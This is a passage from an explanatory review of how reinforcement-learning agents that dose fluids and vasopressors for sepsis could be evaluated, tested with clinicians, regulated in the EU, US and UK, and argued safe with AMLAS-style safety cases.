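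A smaller test with ten simulated patients with low blood pressure shows the problem more clearly. The target was an average pressure of 65 to 80. Under policies trained on groups of patients, flexible timing lowered the average from 81 to 73, which is inside the target range. But the share of time above the lower limit of 65 fell from 77% to 62%, so someone who saw only the average would have chosen the more dangerous policy.

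Evaluations of the dosing agents should therefore report survival, time spent at dangerous blood pressures and how often patients receive high doses of both drugs, and give the effective sample size for each policy.

### From records to a trial

If a policy passes these tests, developers can move towards using it on patients in stages. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes the AI Clinician team's plan to start with simulation studies, then run the system in "shadow mode" at two NHS trusts, with its advice hidden from the doctors on duty, and finally show the advice to clinicians.

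A follow-up study, XP2, would run the system in real time at the bedside in four intensive-care units. In 2026, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* listed the study as not yet enrolling. Doctors would say whether a suggested dose was appropriate and whether it would change their prescription. According to MedPath, another trial registry, they would also say whether they would step in if a machine were about to give the dose automatically.

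For the two dosing agents, the stages might look like this. The reasons to stop are suggestions:

| Stage | What happens | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Researchers estimate results on records from hospitals not used in training | The effective sample is tiny, or the benefit disappears when states, time steps or rewards change |
| Silent running | The agents receive live data, but clinicians on duty don't see their advice | Late or missing readings change the doses, or the agents propose a forbidden combination |
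| Supervised use | Clinicians see both doses and decide what to give | Clinicians often have to prevent serious errors, or accept one dose when it is safe only with the other |
| Randomised trial | Some patients are treated with the agents' advice and others without it | Independent monitors find excess harm or no realistic chance of benefit |

Silent running can reveal problems that don't appear in past records, such as laboratory results that arrive too late to use. However, it can't show whether the agents' treatment works. Once a clinician gives a different dose from the one the agents advised, the patient's condition no longer results from their advice. How the agents behave together over a whole course of treatment remains untested until clinicians start following that advice.

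If a hospital later replaces either agent, the new team should go back to the first stage.

Only a large trial can show whether patients live longer. XP2 plans for 64 participants, including the doctors, which is enough to find practical problems but not to measure survival. A trial would need about 5,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 16% to 14%.

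## Testing explanations with clinicians and operators

During supervised use, the doctor who reads the recommendation is the last defence against a harmful pair of doses. An explanation helps only if it improves the doctor's decision, and researchers have to test this with advice that is sometimes wrong. In the experiments below, clinicians assessed written cases, scans or mannequins, usually with one AI adviser, and their answers did not affect any patient's treatment.

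### What to measure

A person who understands a policy should be able to predict what it will do. Researchers can test this by describing a new patient to doctors and asking which doses the agents will choose, much as researchers tested student volunteers' predictions in the studies of robot teams. But a doctor could correctly predict a bad dose and still give it, so researchers must also record how people respond to correct and incorrect advice.

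Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used two rates for this:

$$\text{acceptance} = \frac{\text{switched to the AI's answer}}{\text{physician wrong at first, AI right}}, \qquad \text{resistance} = \frac{\text{kept own answer}}{\text{physician right at first, AI wrong}}$$

In their study, 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with cited sources. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the benefit had a cost:

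| | No source seemed to support the AI | At least one source did |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptance of correct advice** | 34.0% | 76.9% |
| **Resistance to incorrect advice** | 92.0% | 34.8% |

The second row covers only 48 decisions. The physicians themselves also judged whether a source was supportive, so some of the difference may come from the questions rather than the citations. Still, average accuracy alone would not have revealed this danger.

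An overall score can also rise because people trust the AI more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed 74.6% of correct advice with explanations, up from 69.9% without them. They overrode about as much of the incorrect advice, 37.7% with explanations and 40.0% without. If an AI were right 90% of the time, explanations would raise the overall score by 4 points at these rates, without making people better at spotting its mistakes.

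Time and workload matter too, because a busy doctor may skip an explanation that takes a minute to read.

### Doctors given AI doses

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose fluid and vasopressor doses for patients with sepsis. For some patients, the doctors saw only the medical data. For others, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed in similar cases, the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or those doses with an explanation. The table shows how far each kind of information shifted the doses, on average, from those chosen with the medical data alone:

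| Added information | Fluids (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's advice had a statistically significant effect, but adding an explanation made little difference to the doses or to the time doctors took, which was about 80 seconds per case. These patients had no agreed correct dose, so the results show how much the advice influenced doctors but not whether it improved their decisions.

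The type of explanation may be partly responsible. The explanation listed the five readings that best matched the typical patient in the AI's chosen group, which shows how the AI classified the patient but not why it selected those doses. Several doctors said the listed readings did not seem physiologically plausible.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested whether doctors would stop dangerous AI advice. In a simulated ward, 38 physicians each prescribed for six patients before and after seeing recommendations the researchers had invented. Four of the recommendations were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The physicians said they would stop the AI from automatically carrying out 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. For 92% of the unsafe recommendations, they either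 said they would stop the AI or asked for a senior or second opinion. Every recommendation came with four explanations, so the study can't show whether explanations helped.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of these physicians looked. They looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 for safe advice. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe. The researchers found no clear difference between these two figures, but acknowledge that the sample was too small to detect one reliably. This is therefore only weak evidence that doctors don't turn to explanations when advice looks dangerous.

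Satisfaction ratings would have been a poor substitute for these measurements. In the 2023 experiment, doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice. In the eye-tracking study, the ratings did not correlate with how much the physicians looked at the explanations. The Spanish air traffic staff expected to come to trust their new system through use, but this expectation doesn't show they would notice a bad plan.

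### Explaining wrong advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. They randomly assigned 457 hospital clinicians to see AI predictions with or without explanations, and asked them to identify the causes of patients' breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in percentage points:

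| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard model** | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| **Biased model** | −11.3 | −9.1 |

In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one biased model that predicted pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. Its explanations were heatmaps of the chest X-ray, which highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The heatmaps should have warned clinicians about the bias, but the clinicians' accuracy barely recovered. The small improvement could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better.

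Highlighted images also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* AI predictions raised the neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older language model. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a standard answer. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors.

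The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 cases correctly when it gave its reasoning and 15 when it gave a standard answer, and that extra case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. Radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning after the researchers adjusted for the AI's accuracy, but not when the comparison was limited to cases where every version was equally right or wrong. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) as with a standard answer (30.6%). With a list of five possible diagnoses, they followed a wrong first choice 80% of the time.

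Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect AI advice, while in two others, explanations of incorrect advice lowered their trust in the AI. Only three of the review's 45 studies looked at drug prescriptions, so most of this evidence concerns other tasks, mainly diagnosis.

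### Why the results differ

One possible reason is that some explanations are easier to check than others. A radiologist can compare each step of an argument with the scan, while a heatmap shows which areas of the scan influenced the model's output, but not how. However, the physicians in the skin disease study often gave up correct answers even though they could read the cited sources. A wrong explanation may therefore be especially persuasive if it seems easy to check.

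The type of error also matters. Extreme doses are relatively easy to notice, which may be why doctors in the simulated ward stopped most of them. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists ten correct AI ratings of mammograms, then a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. When the AI was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. These radiologists saw no explanations, so differences in experience and in how readers came to trust the AI can affect reliance even without explanations.

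Time pressure and highly reassuring explanations may encourage people to rely too much on AI, according to *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*. The experiments differ in several such factors at once, so they can't show which design choice matters most.

Deliberately faulty explanations can help separate the effect of an explanation's content from the reassurance of having one. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the reasons given for insulin doses and showed them to clinicians without saying they had been shuffled. If clinicians do just as well with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the content probably isn't helping.

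### When several agents advise

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied how 228 critical care physicians used advice on fluids and vasopressors in complex sepsis cases. The advice came from one AI, but some physicians saw several competing options. Five specialists had rated every possible treatment. Physicians chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time without AI, 56.3% with a single recommendation and 47.9% with two or three options. Neither result with AI differed significantly from the result without it. One participant complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

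Following the single recommendation every time would have led to a top-rated treatment in only 31.8% of cases. Physicians did better by adjusting it. They tended to accept the fluid plan and change the vasopressor plan, which could be dangerous with two agents that trained together. If team A recommends fluids alone and a doctor adds a high dose of vasopressor, the patient gets the harmful combination from the earlier dosing table.

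Agreement between advisers can also mislead people. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 online workers to predict people's incomes, reoffending or dating choices with advice from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was right 70% of the time. With three advisers, participants who had started with the correct answer were much less likely to keep it when all three were wrong than when only two were:

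| Task | Kept correct answer against two AIs | Kept correct answer against three AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 60% | 21% |
| Reoffending | 75% | 42% |
| Dating | 65% | 32% |

The researchers did not choose which cases produced agreement, so the cases that misled all three AIs may also have been more confusing for people. Following a unanimous panel can also be sensible. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, they are right about 93% of the time when they all agree:

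$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3 + 0.3^3} \approx 0.93$$

If the AIs always make the same errors, they are right only 70% of the time even when they agree. The AIs in this experiment learned from the same 500 cases, so their errors were probably not independent.

The dosing agents make different decisions, but their explanations could create a similar illusion. The explanation for a low fluid dose might cite the vasopressor, while the explanation for the vasopressor cites the low fluid dose. The two explanations would seem to confirm each other even if both doses were wrong for the patient. A bedside display should therefore present the doses as a single recommendation from both agents.

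There is less evidence on how people assign responsibility when several agents advise them. Tsuchiya and Baba asked participants whether the AI was responsible for the outcome of a decision. Average ratings stayed below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, regardless of how many AIs gave advice. The participants were not doctors, and their choices could not harm any patient.

In the simulated ward, junior physicians asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior physicians. A researcher playing a nurse persuaded two junior physicians to allow unsafe doses they had planned to stop. A test of the dosing team should therefore record whom doctors consulted as well as what they decided.

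### A test for the two dosing agents

The following protocol is a suggestion for testing explanations before patients receive the team's doses:

| Part of the test | Design |
|---|---|
| Participants | Intensive-care doctors, randomly assigned to three equal groups |
| Groups | Doses without explanations; doses with a separate explanation for each agent; doses with one explanation of the pair |
| Cases | Eight safe and four unsafe pairs of doses per doctor, starting with a safe pair |
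| Procedure | Doctors choose their own doses, see the advice, then make a final choice |
| Primary outcome | Share of unsafe cases in which the doctor's final pair of doses is safe |
| Other outcomes | Changes to safe advice, predictions of the agents' doses for new patients, requests for help, time and workload |

Each dose in an unsafe pair should look reasonable on its own. Researchers could find such pairs by combining agents from separate training runs, as the hospital did in the earlier example, and asking independent specialists which combinations are dangerous. The method being tested would then generate the explanations, because researchers writing them might accidentally hint at the danger.

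The main comparison is between the group with one explanation of the pair and the group without explanations. Festor and colleagues' doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations, but dangerous combinations of ordinary-looking doses are probably harder to spot. Suppose doctors avoid 60% of them without an explanation and 75% with one. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent decisions needed in each group is:

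$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.75 \times 0.25)}{(0.75 - 0.60)^2} \approx 149$$

Decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar, so the study needs more decisions than it would if they were independent. Sivaraman and colleagues planned for correlations between 0.1 and 0.4. With a correlation of 0.2 and four unsafe cases per doctor, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, to about 239 decisions, or 60 doctors, per group. With a correlation of 0.4, each group would need 82 doctors. If the explanation raised the success rate only to 70%, each group would need 142 doctors even at a correlation of 0.2.

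Doctors could also score well by rejecting all advice, so the explanation should not make them reject much more safe advice. Suppose they reject 29% of safe advice without explanations, the rate at which physicians stopped it in the simulated ward. With a correlation of 0.2, a one-sided test at the 5% level would need about 77 doctors per group to have 80% power to rule out a rise of 10 percentage points. Recruiting 86 per group, or 258 in total, would allow for one in ten dropping out. This seems feasible online, where Sivaraman and colleagues recruited 247 physicians.

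These calculations don't account for differences between cases, so researchers should draw the unsafe pairs from a large pool and use simulations to check the sample size before recruiting anyone.

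## What regulators require, in medicine and in aviation

Even if doctors catch every unsafe pair of doses in such a test, the developer must still comply with the law before selling the two dosing agents. Rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom would cover the agents, but none deals specifically with teams of learned agents. Any account of how the rules would apply to this example is therefore an interpretation that no regulator or court has confirmed.

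This section draws on legal texts and official documents, which carry different weight. Laws are binding. Guidance gives a regulator's interpretation of the law, and developers can usually comply with the law in another way. Technical standards are voluntary unless a law adopts them. In February 2026, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, made the international quality standard ISO 13485 part of its binding rules.

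### When the EU treats medical AI as high-risk

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software intended for treatment, and the AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Under the Act's Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an independent assessment before sale.

Organisations called notified bodies carry out these assessments for medical devices. Software that informs treatment decisions generally needs an assessment, and it is in the strictest class if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. The dosing team would probably fall into that class, which would make it high-risk even if a doctor approved every dose.

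However, the AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by a year because standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because device law already gives equal protection |
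| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as emergency patient triage |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for device notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for medical devices |

A dosing team that goes on sale before August 2028 could stay on the market without meeting these duties until its design changes significantly. The AI Act's preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which is one that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. A team sold before August 2028 might have had no AI Act assessment that planned for retraining, so retraining it could end the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't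 changed.

From 2028, a single device assessment will cover both device law and the AI Act, as Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* explains on behalf of Europe's device notified bodies. Where device law lets manufacturers assess their own products by following official standards, they can do so only if they also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

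This arrangement could still change. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of device law. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* reports that, under the proposal, high-risk requirements would apply to medical devices only through further Commission acts. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that Parliament and the member states rejected that change in May 2026, when they agreed the new dates.

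The wider revision of device law is still under negotiation. Parliament's health committee voted on it on 3 December 2026, and the committee's text largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could put patients at risk. Its members have a commercial interest in independent testing, but the concern is reasonable for systems that choose drug doses.

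### What the AI Act will require

The most relevant duties fall mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. The last column of the table suggests how they might apply to the dosing team:

| Article | Main duty | Possible application |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, and test it against measures and thresholds set in advance | Set a limit on dangerous pairs of doses, not only on each agent's errors |
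| 13: transparency | Make the system clear enough for its users to interpret and use the output, and provide instructions on its accuracy and limits | Warn that either dose may be unsafe without the other |
| 14: human oversight | Enable people to understand the system's limits, guard against over-reliance, and override or stop it | Let a doctor reject the whole pair in one step |
| 15: accuracy and robustness | Achieve and declare a suitable level of accuracy, and cope with faults, including those from interaction with other systems | Report results for the pair, including when one agent's readings arrive late |

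None of these articles requires a symbolic model, one made of explicit rules or logic. Article 13 requires a system's instructions to describe its ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". Article 14 refers to available interpretation tools as an aid to oversight. A neural network could meet both articles if the provider shows that doctors can interpret its advice and intervene. There is evidence that explanations often fail to help doctors catch errors, so adding one to the screen would probably not be enough.

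Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that are based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The explanation must include the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The dosing team would be high-risk because it is a medical device, not because of Annex III, so its patients would probably have no right under Article 86. Patients assessed by an emergency triage system could have one, because Annex III includes that use.

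EU data protection law also gives people a right to information about the logic of some fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The ruling probably wouldn't cover doses that a doctor reviews and chooses. But it suggests that giving a patient a symbolic model could fail to meet a legal duty to explain, even if the model is completely accurate.

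### Decision support in the United States

US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns and signals from devices such as patient monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
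3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

The fourth condition comes closest of these rules to requiring a readable policy. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets it out in full. However, it is a condition for avoiding device regulation, so software that fails it can still reach patients if the FDA authorises it as a device. By January 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, many of which use neural networks.

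The dosing team would probably count as a device even if its policies were readable. Its agents would use repeated readings from patient monitors, so it may not meet the first condition. Doctors treating septic shock also have little time to review the basis of a recommendation. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* lists time-critical use among the features that can bring software under FDA oversight.

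The four conditions are law, but the FDA's interpretation of them is not binding. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the January 2026 guidance doesn't specifically mention artificial intelligence, so reading it as requiring a particular kind of AI model would be a mistake.

### Updates, transparency and automatic dosing

Several other FDA documents would matter once the dosing team counted as a device:

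| Subject | Status |
|---|---|
| Pre-authorised change plans for AI | Final guidance, December 2024, reissued August 2025 |
| Managing AI devices throughout their life | Draft guidance, January 2025 |
| Transparency of machine-learning devices | Joint principles with UK and Canadian regulators, June 2024 |
| Devices that adjust treatment automatically | Final guidance, September 2023 |
| Clinical evaluation of medical software | Withdrawn, January 2026 |

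Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a device along with a plan for future changes to it. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA recommends that the plan describe each change, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and assess its benefits and risks. The assessment should also cover how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

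In its draft guidance on AI devices, the FDA recommends that manufacturers explain how the model works, describe the data used to develop and test it, report its performance in relevant groups of patients, and plan how to monitor that performance after release. The draft shows what the FDA is considering but is not for implementation, so developers should check whether a final version has replaced it. Transparency is similarly broad in the joint principles, which include communicating the model's logic when that information is available.

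If infusion pumps carried out the agents' doses automatically, the team would become a closed-loop device, which measures a patient's condition and adjusts treatment in response. The FDA recommends testing how these devices behave when sensors fail, when the patient responds unusually, and when control passes back to a clinician. It also recommends planning a safe fallback. With two agents, the fallback has to cover both drugs, because stopping only the vasopressor while the fluid agent keeps running could be more dangerous than stopping neither.

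Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports that the FDA withdrew its guidance on clinical evaluation the day after it revised its decision-support guidance. The withdrawal removes one recommended way to organise clinical evidence, but manufacturers still have to provide the evidence that device law requires.

### The United Kingdom

The UK regulates medical AI mainly through its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which have no separate category for high-risk AI. Stronger duties to monitor devices after sale began in Great Britain in June 2025. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulation, so the revision now under negotiation in Brussels could change the rules there.

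The UK regulator, the MHRA, helped write the transparency principles and similar ones on change plans. These principles are not binding. Mandatory standards for health software in England require a clinical safety case, but they don't specify what kind of model the software must use.

### Aviation and levels of automation

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not apply directly to aviation products. Instead, the Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules, without interfering with the sector's existing approval system. The 2026 amendment made the provisions that set up this arrangement apply from 27 July.

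The most detailed account of what the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, expects comes from a concept paper it published in March 2024. It is guidance, and it ties the need for explanation to what the system does:

| Level | Role of the AI | Explanation for the person using it |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Presents or enhances information | Little beyond existing human-factors guidance |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | Understandable, relevant information about the output, at the right time |
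| 2A | Carries out decisions and actions under a person's direction and supervision | The same, with enough information to supervise the system |
| 2B | Works towards a shared goal with a person and can adapt the division of work | The same, with support for a shared understanding of the situation |
| 3 | Acts with much greater independence | Outside the scope of the 2024 paper |

EASA separates these explanations from those for engineers, certification staff and accident investigators. A controller may need one relevant reason within seconds, while an investigator later needs recorded data to explain what the system did. This fits the Spanish traffic trials, in which staff used detailed explanations mainly to learn the system. EASA also expects developers to show that an explanation is valid, so a plausible but unfaithful surrogate would not be enough.

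The concept paper covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning for later work, so its detailed objectives do not cover a team of learned agents like the one that delays flights in the Spanish study. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI. These proposals do not bind developers until EASA adopts them and an aviation rule makes them applicable.

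EASA has no authority over hospitals, but its levels are a useful comparison. The dosing team would resemble a level 1B system if doctors chose every dose, and a level 2 or 3 system if pumps acted on the agents' decisions.

### One device or two

The number of devices depends on what the manufacturer puts on the market and what it intends the product to do, not on the number of neural networks. If one company sells the two agents as a system that recommends a pair of doses, regulators would probably treat them as a single device. If two companies sell separate fluid and vasopressor advisers, regulators would probably treat them as two devices.

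Selling the agents as separate devices wouldn't remove the need for evidence that they are safe together. If a manufacturer intends its device for use with another, EU device law requires the whole combination to be safe. Agents that trained together are better sold as a single device, because one manufacturer is then clearly responsible for the pair.

If that manufacturer buys one agent from another company, the two companies will have to agree in writing, under Article 25 of the AI Act, on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. For the dosing team, the agreement should cover access to the central critic, since several checks on the joint action depend on it. The duty doesn't apply to suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

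### Retraining one agent

Retraining the fluid agent leaves the vasopressor agent's software unchanged, but much of the evidence about the vasopressor agent no longer applies. Tests of its code and its response to invalid readings should still be valid. Results for the pair, including survival estimates, joint fidelity and the share of patients who receive high doses of both drugs, apply only to the pairing with the old fluid agent.

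A pre-authorised change plan for the US could look like this. The limits are illustrative, and the FDA would have to agree to them:

| Part of the plan | Retraining the fluid agent |
|---|---|
| Description | Retrain once a year on new records, with the same observations, dose levels and intended patients |
| Testing | Pair the new agent with the current vasopressor agent and test them on patients not used in training |
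| Acceptance | Reject the update if estimated survival falls by more than a set margin, or if the pair breaks a safety limit |
| Impact assessment | Compare the new pair with the old one and consider later changes to the vasopressor agent |

Updating the two agents under separate plans could produce combinations that nobody has tested. If each agent has its original version and three updates, there are 4 × 4 = 16 possible pairs. Testing each new fluid agent only with the original vasopressor agent, and each new vasopressor agent only with the original fluid agent, covers seven of them, including the original pair. The plan should therefore specify which pairs of versions are approved and require the software to block all others.

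The AI Act will have a similar arrangement for systems that continue to learn after sale. Substantial modifications will require a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment will not count as substantial. Device law applies separately, so a manufacturer may also need its notified body to approve a change.

The hospital that replaced team A's vasopressor agent could take on much more responsibility than it expected. From August 2028, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system will become its provider under Article 25. The original provider will generally have to give the new one technical documents, information about known limitations and ways the system can fail, and access for testing. The hospital might have learned from this that team A's fluid agent relied on its partner to withhold the vasopressor.

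### Logs and incident reports

The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system after sale. Providers and hospitals will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. The Act does not list what a dosing team should record. To reconstruct a harmful dose, an investigator would need at least:

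- what each agent observed and which dose it proposed
- any change made by a shield
- what the doctor saw, accepted or changed, and what the patient received
- the version of each agent, with times from a common clock

Manufacturers in the EU and Great Britain must report a serious incident with a medical device within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. US manufacturers generally have 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm. US hospitals must report deaths linked to a device within 10 working days.

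A manufacturer may have to file a report even if neither agent malfunctioned. US manufacturers must report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to, and in the EU an incident can arise from inadequate instructions. If two companies made the agents, both might have to report the same harmful pair of doses. The AI Act has its own reporting duty, but for medical devices it covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, since device law already covers injuries.

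### What an extracted tree could help with

A pair of trees could help the dosing team's developer meet several of these duties. It could reveal hazardous combinations for the risk assessment under Article 9, help doctors interpret the doses under Articles 13 and 14, and give US doctors something to review. It could also show investigators which readings led to each proposed dose, if the log contains those readings.

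If the networks still produce the recommendation, however, a doctor who reviews the trees may be reviewing the wrong basis for it. The developer would then have to report the trees' joint fidelity and warn doctors when the trees and the networks disagree.

Replacing the networks with trees wouldn't free the developer from EU rules. Software that recommends doses is a medical device whether or not people can read it. The AI Act's preamble excludes systems that only execute rules defined solely by people, but these trees are learned from data, so they would probably still count as AI. The developer would still have to show that the trees dose patients safely.

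## Building the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "the two dosing agents never propose high doses of both drugs together". The evidence consists of test results, proofs and records, and the argument explains why they are enough to justify the claim.

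Developers usually split a broad claim into narrower ones until each can rest on specific evidence. Many draw the result in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram that also has symbols for assumptions and the context of use. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that the argument holds only in the stated context. A safety case for adults in intensive care would therefore not cover children or an emergency department.

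The medical studies in this section used past records and a single policy for both drugs. The other detailed example is a simulated vehicle, and the safety case for the dosing team is invented.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method from the University of York for building a safety case alongside a learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

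1. **Scoping.** Developers take the safety requirements for the whole system and decide which of them the learned component must meet.
2. **Safety requirements.** They translate these into measurable requirements for the model, including how it should cope with unusual inputs.
3. **Data.** They collect relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data, and divide it into separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
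4. **Learning.** They train several models, choose one and record their reasons.
5. **Verification.** Independent testers try to make the model fail, using data that the developers have never seen.
6. **Deployment.** The developers test the model inside the real system and plan how to monitor it.

Each stage adds a part to the argument, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage if one fails. The full process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the process to a car's emergency braking system.

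AMLAS assumes that the requirements for the whole system are already correct, which is a serious limitation for a team of agents. If nobody has listed a double high dose as a hazard, each dosing agent could pass all six stages without anyone testing for it.

NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (2023) adapts the method to medicine. It recommends involving clinicians from the first hazard analysis onwards and considering case by case whether explainability should be a safety requirement. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes adding explanations to the safety case and hazard log, because existing frameworks have no consistent way to do this.

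AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to agents that learn by acting. The adapted version, AMLAS-RL, replaces AMLAS's three datasets with plans for training, internal testing and verification, and the developers do not see the verification plan. It also logs sequences of states before a failure, because a harmful outcome may result from many earlier actions.

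They tried the method on one simulated delivery vehicle. Independent tests used 500 missions with random starting positions and 250 that started close to an obstacle:

| Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Collide in at most 10% of missions | 5.4% | 7.6% |

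The vehicle seemed to meet every requirement until the testers chose harder starting positions. Even the 500 missions with random starts only narrow the true success rate to a plausible range of 56% to 65%, and an average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones doesn't show that every mission stayed below 20.

### Redesigning a sepsis policy around one hazard

Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, started from a published policy that recommends fluid and vasopressor doses. Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers looked for ways in which vasopressor treatment could go wrong. They used a list of prompts, such as "omission", "late" and "incorrect", and identified six hazards:

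- the patient gets no vasopressor
- the patient gets a vasopressor unnecessarily
- the patient gets the wrong vasopressor
- a single dose is wrong
- the dose changes suddenly
- treatment starts late

The study focused on sudden changes in dose. The usual vasopressor, norepinephrine, wears off within minutes, so a sharp cut can make blood pressure collapse. A sharp increase can cause dangerously high blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm. The team traced this hazard to 19 possible causes, including a kinked tube and a badly designed reward.

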